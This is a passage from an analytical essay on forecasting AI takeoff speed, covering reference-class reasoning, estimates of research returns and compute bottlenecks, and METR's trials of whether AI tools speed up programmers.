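A single process can also support more than one conclusion. The chess result holds for a fixed program running on increasingly powerful computers. But programmers were improving the programs too. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than IBM's Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power.

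Yudkowsky warns against choosing whichever comparison matches one's hunch. He also thinks it is a mistake to count how many comparisons favour each side, as if AI's growth curve would be drawn at random from those in history. All the historical cases happened, so they must reflect different relationships between effort and results. He would rather look for a causal model that fits all of them and then ask what it implies about AI.

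A forecast based on past events can change enormously depending on which events are used. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 from various sets of past events. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the sets. He was not estimating takeoff speed, but forecasters who use comparisons to estimate it face the same difficulty.

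An older example is the historian Henry Adams, whom *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts among the forerunners of today's believers in a technological singularity. Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and took this as a sign of how technology in general progresses. He later extended the pattern to human thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

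A comparison might be sound without giving anyone skill at forecasting. Nobody has learned to forecast evolution by predicting the intelligence of one ancestral species after another and checking the results. People know about these long processes from reconstructing them afterwards, which gives them material for arguments but no practice at forecasting. Chip engineers are better placed because they could compare many generations of chips with what they expected, but their experience is of how fast chips improve when humans design them.

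### Old trends under new conditions

Kurzweil had a graph of Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The graph continued at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him why the pace wouldn't change once minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. He also suggested that making better chips might get harder as fast as the machines got better at solving problems.

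Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as a law of nature when it was the result of engineers' work. He supported his view with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that a pattern observed under one regime may break when the regime changes, so forecasters need to understand the behaviour that produced the pattern. For example, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate, economists observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve accepted higher inflation in the hope of reducing unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship shifted.

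Moore's law describes the progress made by engineers whose brains always ran at the same human speed. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine engineers who think a million times faster and get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. He acknowledges that they might have to wait for factories and experiments, but it would still be strange to expect the next generation of chips to take them another 18 months.

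The opposing position is the outside view, which predicts an outcome from similar past cases. For example, people can better predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips in detail. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent on takeoff, applied this method to the whole of history. He counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If AI brings another jump of the same kind, he reasoned, the transition will take a few years at most, and the economy will then double in between a week and a month.

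Hanson thought Yudkowsky's alternative relied on quantities nobody had measured, such as how hard it is to improve a mind. Such concepts are easy to invent, so he wanted people to test them first on familiar matters, where they can find out if they are wrong. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. Experiments also support the outside view, since people who plan a project in detail are often much too optimistic about when they will finish.

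Yudkowsky replied that those experiments involved projects very similar to earlier ones. This year's Christmas shopping is a lot like last year's, but AI that designs AI may differ from farming and industry more than those two differ from each other. People also take different outside views. Kurzweil compares the singularity with Moore's law, Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming, and one online commenter compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* adds that there is no rule for when to extend a trend. Nobody would use the history of economic growth to judge whether a single bomb could kill everyone, but that is only because people have already thought about how bombs work.

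Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing such comparisons by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the supposed pattern would still hold. By this test, Moore's law seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophes. Hanson's pattern was more fragile. If Protestantism was a historical accident, and the industrial revolution would not have happened without it, then the date of the industrial revolution was partly an accident too and is a poor basis for predicting the next transition. A defender of Hanson's pattern would have to deny at least one of those assumptions.

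The Lucas critique is a good reason not to extend an old trend without asking what produced it. But it can't be used to predict the new trend, and it also counts against Yudkowsky's own intuitions. If AI researchers break the old relationships between effort and progress, people's intuitions about those relationships may become useless too. He admitted that his model gave only vague, qualitative predictions. Hanson has to claim that the past is similar enough to guide us. Even if he is right, nobody has had practice at predicting such transitions, since there have been only four and three came before written history. On either view, the evidence for a takeoff speed has to come from an argument that others can inspect.

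### How much one takeoff could teach

Suppose Ana gives a fast takeoff an 80 percent chance and Ben gives it 20 percent. If takeoff is fast, the evidence will favour Ana by 4 to 1, because she gave that outcome four times the probability Ben did. If it is slow, the evidence will favour Ben by the same ratio. Either way, someone who had trusted them equally would then be only 80 percent confident that the winner had the better view, and the evidence would come too late for anyone to use.

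Now suppose that Ana and Ben also disagree by 80 to 20 percent on five smaller questions, all of which have answers within a year. If all five go Ana's way, the odds multiply:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1

If only four of the five questions go her way, the one that favours Ben cancels one of hers, and the odds are 64 to 1. If she wins three and loses two, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as after one question in her favour. Even that weaker evidence would arrive in time to be useful.

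The multiplication works only if the questions are independent. If all five depend on whether one company finishes a new model on time, they count as one question, and the evidence is worth about 4 to 1 again.

The questions also have to be relevant to takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Nobody should believe this, because predicting elections well doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings. Odds of 1,024 to 1 from questions unrelated to takeoff would be just as useless. Ana and Ben therefore need questions that will be settled soon and that their views of takeoff lead them to answer differently. These may be hard to find, because a fast takeoff and a slow one could look much the same until quite late.

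### What follows if nobody is an expert

The argument applies to confident sceptics as much as to confident believers. A programmer may feel certain that AI research will never lead to a takeoff, and a theorist may feel certain that it will, but neither has seen one. The programmer may know far more about today's tools, and the theorist may have spent longer on the arguments. Both can offer what they know as evidence, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to ask others to trust their intuitions about the speed of takeoff.

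Even if nobody has takeoff expertise, it also doesn't follow that takeoff will be slow. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander describes people who say that the future of AI is completely uncertain and conclude that everything will be fine. Someone who has no idea what will happen can't rule out the alarming possibilities. A general distrust of new theories doesn't make slow takeoff the default either. Hanson shared that distrust, and his preferred method led him to expect an economy that doubles at least once a month.

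Fisher and Severini argue that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about history and how technology changes, not about technical facts. They place a heavy burden of proof on people who call the transformation inevitable. That is fair, because "inevitable" is a very strong claim. But someone who gives a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance isn't calling it inevitable, and someone who gives it a 1 percent chance is as confident as someone who gives it 99 percent and has just as much to justify.

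Sceptics can make a better case by pointing to the obstacles to a fast takeoff. These may well justify giving it a low probability, but how low depends on how serious the obstacles are.

Ignorance also doesn't make the possibilities equally likely. Someone who divides them into "fast" and "slow" and gives each the same chance will put a fast takeoff at 50 percent. With the same knowledge of AI, they would have put it at 25 percent if they had divided the possibilities into months or less, years, decades and never.

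The argument against takeoff expertise is based on how people acquire skill, so a forecaster can answer it with evidence. They would have to name a judgment that matters to takeoff, and show that they have made it many times and found out how often they were right. The argument can sound like "I don't know, so you can't know either!", which Yudkowsky is suspicious of, but that reasoning leaves no room for such evidence.

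## Which parts of a takeoff forecast experience can teach

A forecast of takeoff speed combines several smaller judgments, and people get far more practice at some than at others. AI researchers often find out within days whether an experiment worked, but nobody has yet seen how fast research goes when AI does all of it. If expertise is as fractionated here as in other professions, someone could be skilled at predicting whether an experiment will work, have no skill at predicting the speed of fully automated research, and feel equally sure of both predictions. Writing down the simplest model of AI improving AI makes it easier to see which judgments a forecast needs.

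### The simplest model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. To describe how A grows, forecasters usually borrow a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A improves, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly research output responds to more labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves A by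 the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the group adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks as A grows.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Better software is then the only source of extra researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L, and combining the constants into k, gives:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β)

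Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β, roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The threshold is 1, as it was for the neutrons in Fermi's pile. When r is above 1, each improvement in software supplies more than enough extra labour to make up for ideas getting harder to find, so growth speeds up. When r is below 1, it supplies too little, and growth slows down.

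Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, each takes 13 percent less time than the last, and ten doublings take about 70 months. At r = 1, each takes 12 months, and ten take 120 months. At r = 0.8, each takes 15 percent longer than the last, and ten take about 242 months.

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, which would take about six, ten or twenty years under these three values of r. If r is 1.2, the formula implies that all the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, take only another 23 months, whereas if r is 0.8, the eleventh doubling alone takes four years. A modest numerical error, such as judging r to be 1.2 when it is really 0.8, could therefore lead a forecaster to predict an intelligence explosion that doesn't happen.

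Early experience would do little to reveal the mistake. The first two doublings take about 22 months at r = 1.2 and 26 months at r = 0.8, and nobody can measure AI software efficiency precisely enough to distinguish them reliably.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes this comparison for three kinds of AI, measuring effort by the number of published papers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) also uses data on computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these figures and adds a new estimate, based mainly on how much less computing power AI now needs to reach a given test score.

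| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing power needed to run AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli also lists a 2024 estimate of 0.83, which Ege Erdil and colleagues derived from computer chess. Another Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), had put r between 1 and 4. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values above and below 1.

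Taken at face value, the higher estimates imply a very fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central figures for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists normally expect λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so this figure may partly reflect faults in the data.

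Whether r comes out above or below 1 can depend on how researchers measure effort. Papers are a poor measure of the work that goes into training models, so Ho and Whitfill tried a second method for language models, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power. Their figures give an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from papers. But this method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere. Outside research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would raise r.

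Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is the ratio of two growth rates, measured in logarithms. AI's efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, 49 percent produced an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, but it does show how close the published evidence falls to the dividing line. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether there is an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24 percent.

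Estimates of r based on past data may also be biased. Chan and colleagues point out that software improved while computing power was growing very fast, and that some of the improvements help only in large models. With fixed hardware, r could therefore be lower than past data suggest. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Nobody learns to estimate r through practice, because no event reveals its true value for people to check their guesses against.

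### Who finds out whether they were right

People who can't judge r may still be skilled at judging things that bear on it. The table lists seven inputs to a takeoff forecast, starting with those people get the most feedback on.

| Input | Who gets feedback | How soon | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an experiment will work | The researchers who run it | Hours to weeks | Clear on the chosen measure, less so on whether the result holds in larger models |
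| Gains from scale | Companies that train the largest models | Months | Clear for how well a model predicts text, less so for what it can do |
| The share of research tasks AI can do | People who test or use each new model | Weeks to months | Clear for single tasks, unclear for the total |
| How fast algorithms improve | People who study the whole field | Years | Poor, as estimates differ widely |
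| Computing power as a bottleneck | Researchers who run short of it, but only under present conditions | No test yet at the scale of a takeoff | Poor |
| Returns once people are out of the loop | Nobody | Not yet | None |
| Returns beyond human ability | Nobody, for AI research as a whole | Not yet | None |

Researchers are well placed to learn which experiments will work, because they run many and quickly get numerical results. Patel's example is a language model's initial training, where a standard measure of progress is how well the model predicts unseen text. Cindy Wu, an AI researcher, objected that choosing a measure AI can't game is most of the work. Patel answered that real advances show up on many measures at once, as when a design invented for translation turned out to be good at generating images. That is a reasonable defence of the measures, but researchers took years to learn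 how general that design was. They may well be able to predict next week's score before they know which scores will matter.

There is also some evidence that experiments have valid cues researchers don't fully use. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were in some situations better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. The comparison resembles Meehl's between formulas and clinicians, and it suggests that experienced researchers' intuitions about experiments could be better.

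The gains from scale are regular enough that researchers can often predict them by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results, and extending it to a larger model. They find out whether they were right when they train the larger model. But the simplest model of takeoff holds hardware fixed, so it leaves out the gains they have learned to predict. A researcher who has watched AI improve for a decade has mostly seen software improve while computing power grew, and may find it hard to imagine one happening without the other.

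Anyone who uses AI for research can try a new model on a recent problem and see whether it succeeds. Tadepalli used METR's "time horizon" to get from such trials to the share of all research that AI can do. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculated from the spread of lengths among METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. Because that spread is uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 73 percent.

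The calculation also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that real research resembles the test tasks. Those tasks take people at most 16 hours, as Ord notes, while a research project can take months. Anthropic has divided its own research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Its staff therefore get better feedback on this input than anyone outside. An impression of how much AI speeds up one's own work is not a measure of how far that work is automated, since AI may be able to do many tasks without saving much time overall.

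Researchers get much worse feedback on how fast algorithms improve. Chan and colleagues report that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, and part of the fall comes from better hardware. Researchers see individual improvements but get no yearly measure of how much the whole field has improved.

They may not know where the improvement came from either. Ho and Whitfill wanted experiments on how much software progress comes from better data, and thought that a large share would make an intelligence explosion less likely. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, later compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better model designs did. Patel still concluded that AI could automate this kind of progress, because the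 data had improved mainly through machine-learning researchers finding better ways to filter and generate text, and AI that could do their jobs could do this too. If so, the same result would count for or against an explosion depending on whether the better data came from these researchers' work or from expert demonstrations and tests in the physical world, which would be much harder to speed up than filtering.

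### Whether computing power would hold research back

The most common objection to the simplest model is that research needs more than labour. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on computer chips, and a million extra researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting. The strength of this objection depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by designing experiments better, and an explosion still requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, computing power caps research output however many researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved.

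Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that they could use computing power in place of employees, and the first estimate of σ was 2.58.

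Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and supposed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models, rather than just computing power. Such experiments had become more expensive, even relative to salaries. With this change, the same 27 yearly observations gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

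We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They call this their coarsest variable. This assumption matters most to the second version, because there it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

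Forethought answers the objection by arguing that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run experiments faster and faster. This argument works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but if each generation of models needs correspondingly larger experiments, the extra size cancels out the efficiency gain. A company that can train a better model with the same chips still needs all of those chips to test an idea at full scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but Chan and colleagues think more data is needed to say how far they can extrapolate.

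In a middle case, more labour always helps, but it helps less without more computing power. Ho and Whitfill looked at how companies divide their research money and guessed that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research output and labour for one third. An explosion then requires a third of r, instead of r itself, to exceed 1, and all their estimates are too low for that.

A bottleneck wouldn't necessarily make takeoff slow. In one example from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. This limit rules out runaway growth but could still allow decades of progress in a year, at least until ideas got much harder to find. If σ is 0.5, and labour and computing power start out equally important, the same formula gives a maximum speedup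 of only 2-fold. The disputed values of σ therefore imply anything from no real limit to one that would make takeoff barely noticeable.

Researchers who have waited in a queue for chips know that more computing power would help them now. They learned this at companies with thousands of researchers and a rapidly growing stock of chips. In a software-driven takeoff, the stock would stay the same while the number of researchers rose enormously, and no company has tried that. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes and measuring how much each researcher improves the software. This would give feedback on how much progress depends on computing power, though at a far smaller scale than a takeoff.

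### Research without people

Two researchers at METR wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists. In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), they said the relationship they were least sure of was how much an increase in AI's abilities would raise the rate at which algorithms improve. They didn't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

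In a takeoff, research groups could become far larger than they are now. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, in a day. In one test of AI on research tasks, a human working day corresponded to about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the result would still be in the millions if it were ten times too high. Frontier companies employ thousands of people, and nobody has managed a research group of 20 million, let alone one whose members are copies of the same AI and may all have the same bad ideas.

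Takeoff forecasts also apply Jones's formula far outside the conditions in which economists tested it. They developed it for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. The formula doesn't limit how much work people can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress at once. Ho and Whitfill find this absurd, because some experiments would have to wait for the results of others even if every researcher were as good as Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

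Tadepalli uses Radford to make a different objection, which is that the simplest model counts only the total amount of labour, so enough first-year students could do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes how efficiently AI does the tasks it can do from the share of tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do some tasks, those tasks get done only as fast as people can do them. A fixed stock of chips has to cover more work if AI can do more tasks without becoming more efficient. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations.

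In Tadepalli's equations, superhuman research taste would still be only a gain in efficiency on one task. The benefit might be much larger, but Ho and Whitfill found very little data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two ordinary ones or two thousand. AI's superhuman results in other fields don't settle this. Patel observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't do his video editor's job.

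Forecasters also have to guess how far software could improve before reaching its limits, which no one has seen happen. Forethought assumed that AI able to do all AI research could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient, which it equated to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. People who agree that r is above 1 can therefore still expect explosions of very different sizes.

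### How fast the AI itself could learn

The psychology of expertise might apply to the AI as well as to the people who forecast it. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, argued that machine-learning systems, like human experts, become skilled by learning which patterns predict what. They too need practice and feedback. Thinking alone would not teach an AI to predict how societies behave, and if it had to wait for events to unfold, it might take as long to learn as a person does.

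Sotala nevertheless doubted that this would hold an AI back for long. Whether an environment has valid cues depends partly on who is looking for them. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists learned from theory what to measure. Software can judge people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends can. An AI might find usable patterns in fields where human experts have found none.

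An AI might also learn more from each observation. Klein found that people imagining how a situation will develop usually handle about three causes and six steps. In one of his examples, a professor predicted how unemployment would rise as Poland moved to a market economy. It rose more slowly than he expected, apparently because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants. The professor's reasoning was explicit enough for him to see which cause he had left out. Sotala expected an AI with a larger working memory to run far bigger simulations and correct them in the same way.

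Finally, an AI could begin with subjects it can learn without waiting for events in the physical world. Sotala suggested that it could become superhuman at mathematics by learning from a large library of worked proofs, and then use that ability to write better software for itself. Sotala knew of no substantial minimum for how long this would take, and thought it plausible that AI could become a dominant power within days or weeks. In the abstract of the revised manuscript, Sotala is more cautious, omitting the days and weeks and concluding only that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence.

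Not knowing a minimum time is a weak reason to expect a short one. But Sotala's argument does show that "skill needs feedback" can't by itself establish a slow takeoff, because the delay depends on the subject. In AI research, an AI can change some code, run it and see the result without anyone's help, while in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it became superhuman at medicine. Even in AI research, some lessons come only from training a large model, which can take months. A cleverer AI would have to wait too, unless it could predict the result from smaller runs.

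### If r changes along the way

All the calculations so far keep r constant, but it would almost certainly change. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. A gradual fall could easily mislead observers. Suppose again that β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, but that r starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.05 with each doubling. The doublings get shorter until the fifth, which takes eight and a half months. After the sixth they lengthen again, and the tenth takes 12 months, the same as the first. Everyone involved would have direct experience of accelerating progress for about four years, and then the acceleration would end without any sudden change to warn them.

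Early measurements may not show the form of the equation either. The two curves, for example, almost coincide for four months, although only one goes to infinity. Ord still counts a measured return above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but small differences near the dividing line lead to very different behaviour, and measurements of AI's abilities are rough.

The choice of scale also affects whether progress seems to be speeding up. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is logarithmic in a player's odds of winning, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. AI researchers who report that progress is speeding up may be right on one reasonable scale and wrong on another.

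The pattern of growth may also change once nobody can make the rounds of improvement any shorter. Ord thinks AI could then grow at a fast but constant percentage rate before levelling off near some limit. Someone who learned about takeoff while the growth rate was still rising would have learned a pattern that doesn't hold afterwards.

Staff at AI companies can learn one quantity in this account from experience, which is how long a round of training takes. They go through many rounds, so they can also see whether AI has made them shorter. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report these times. Staff could forecast how long the next round will take and check the forecast within months, which is better feedback than most takeoff forecasts offer. This feedback would also be useful to people who don't expect runaway growth because, as Ord points out, even if AI only made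 progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances.

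## Whether AI engineers can feel how much AI speeds them up

Engineers who use AI every day seem to have a better claim to expertise than anyone else with views on takeoff. They regularly do similar work, soon find out whether their programs run, and have used several generations of AI tools. Their impressions also affect forecasts. The AI Futures Project's simple model of when AI will take over coding starts with how many times faster AI makes coding now, and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. In 2026 Kokotajlo set the starting figure at 2. He relied partly on a survey in which Anthropic's staff had given an average of 4, and he treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Going from 2 to 4 takes about 1.6 doublings of the excess, and going from 1.04 to 2 takes about 4.6, so a mistaken impression could shift the forecast considerably.

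### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that tested this kind of impression. METR paid $150 an hour to 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Most of those who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

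The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had shortened them by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the true slowdown may have been slight, but a 20 percent saving was well outside the interval. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economics experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the machine-learning experts predicted a saving of 38 percent and the economics experts 39 percent.

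The same programmers were fairly good at predicting how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about whether AI would make it longer or shorter. Evidently, people can have what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some judgments in their field but not others, even within a single two-hour task.

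The slowdown result is now out of date. It came from early tools in a setting that was hard for AI: the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers already knew them very well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings and thought that better AI might soon speed up even these programmers. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is more likely to have lasted, because it had little to do with how good the tools were.

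### Why daily use can mislead

Programmers get quick, clear feedback on whether their code works, but not on how much time AI has saved them. They see how long a task took with AI, but have to guess how long it would have taken without it, because they can't come to the same task fresh a second time.

Programmers could compare many different tasks instead, but task times vary too much. Suppose a programmer's tasks often take half or twice as long as expected for reasons unrelated to AI. After eight tasks with AI and eight without, chance alone will typically throw the comparison off by about 40 percent in either direction, which could easily hide a true effect of 20 percent. To reduce the typical error to 10 percent, the programmer would need to time about a hundred tasks with AI and a hundred without. The programmers in the trial completed about 15 tasks each. Outside a trial, programmers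 would also naturally choose to use AI for the tasks it suits.

Random variation explains why experience didn't correct the programmers, but not why they were too optimistic on average. They may have judged time by effort, answering "Was that easier?" instead of the harder question, "Was that faster than it would have been without AI?", without noticing. Becker and colleagues went through screen recordings of 74 tasks and found that when programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and were idle slightly more. Some said that working with AI took less effort. But this explanation is a conjecture, and Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence on whether programmers had traded speed for ease.

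Some of the extra work AI creates also falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individuals were still producing more with AI, but the time their teams spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than individual output. A programmer who saves an afternoon may never connect it with the hours a colleague spent reviewing the code, or with a fault that appeared a month later.

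### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The following February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

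This kind of selection hides the largest benefits. Suppose a programmer has three tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts one of them to an hour and the other two to nine and a half hours each, so it shortens the total by a third. If the programmer withholds the first task from the trial, the measured saving will be only 5 percent.

The remaining data had problems too. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One programmer completed none of the tasks the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI.

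The ten returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. It also thought AI was likely speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and people. Using assumptions that deliberately leaned towards high speedups, it raised the estimated overall speedup from about 6 percent to 20 percent.

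People who turn down paid work rather than give up AI must think it helps them a great deal. But they may value it for saving hours or for making the same hours more pleasant, so their refusals don't measure how much it speeds them up. One programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which is both slower and more tiring.

### Three kinds of speedup

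People who argue about how much AI speeds up research often mean different things by "speedup". A task speedup is how many times faster someone finishes a particular task with AI. A personal speedup is how many times more work a person gets done in total with AI. An overall speedup is how many times faster AI is improving, at one company or across the field, because of AI's help.

A large task speedup can produce a modest personal one. Suppose an engineer spends half of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The 20 hours of coding shrink to 2.5, but the other 20 hours of meetings, reading and planning stay the same. The week's work takes 22.5 hours, a personal speedup of about 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2.

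People also change what they do when part of their work takes less time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) found that if each line was as good as before, the figure implied a personal speedup above 2 from coding agents alone in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. The condition that each line be as good as before is also hard to meet, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or engineers may use it for programs they previously thought weren't worth writing.

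In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median answers were that AI had made participants 3 times faster but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected the answers about speed to be higher. Participants estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025, about when the programmers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the participants had no better way to check their estimates than those programmers did.

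Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter definition of a personal speedup. AI gives a company's staff a speedup of 4 if the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance and have its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring or working less well. The speedup has to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain from its Claude Mythos model, but the post calls a gain that large very unlikely under this definition.

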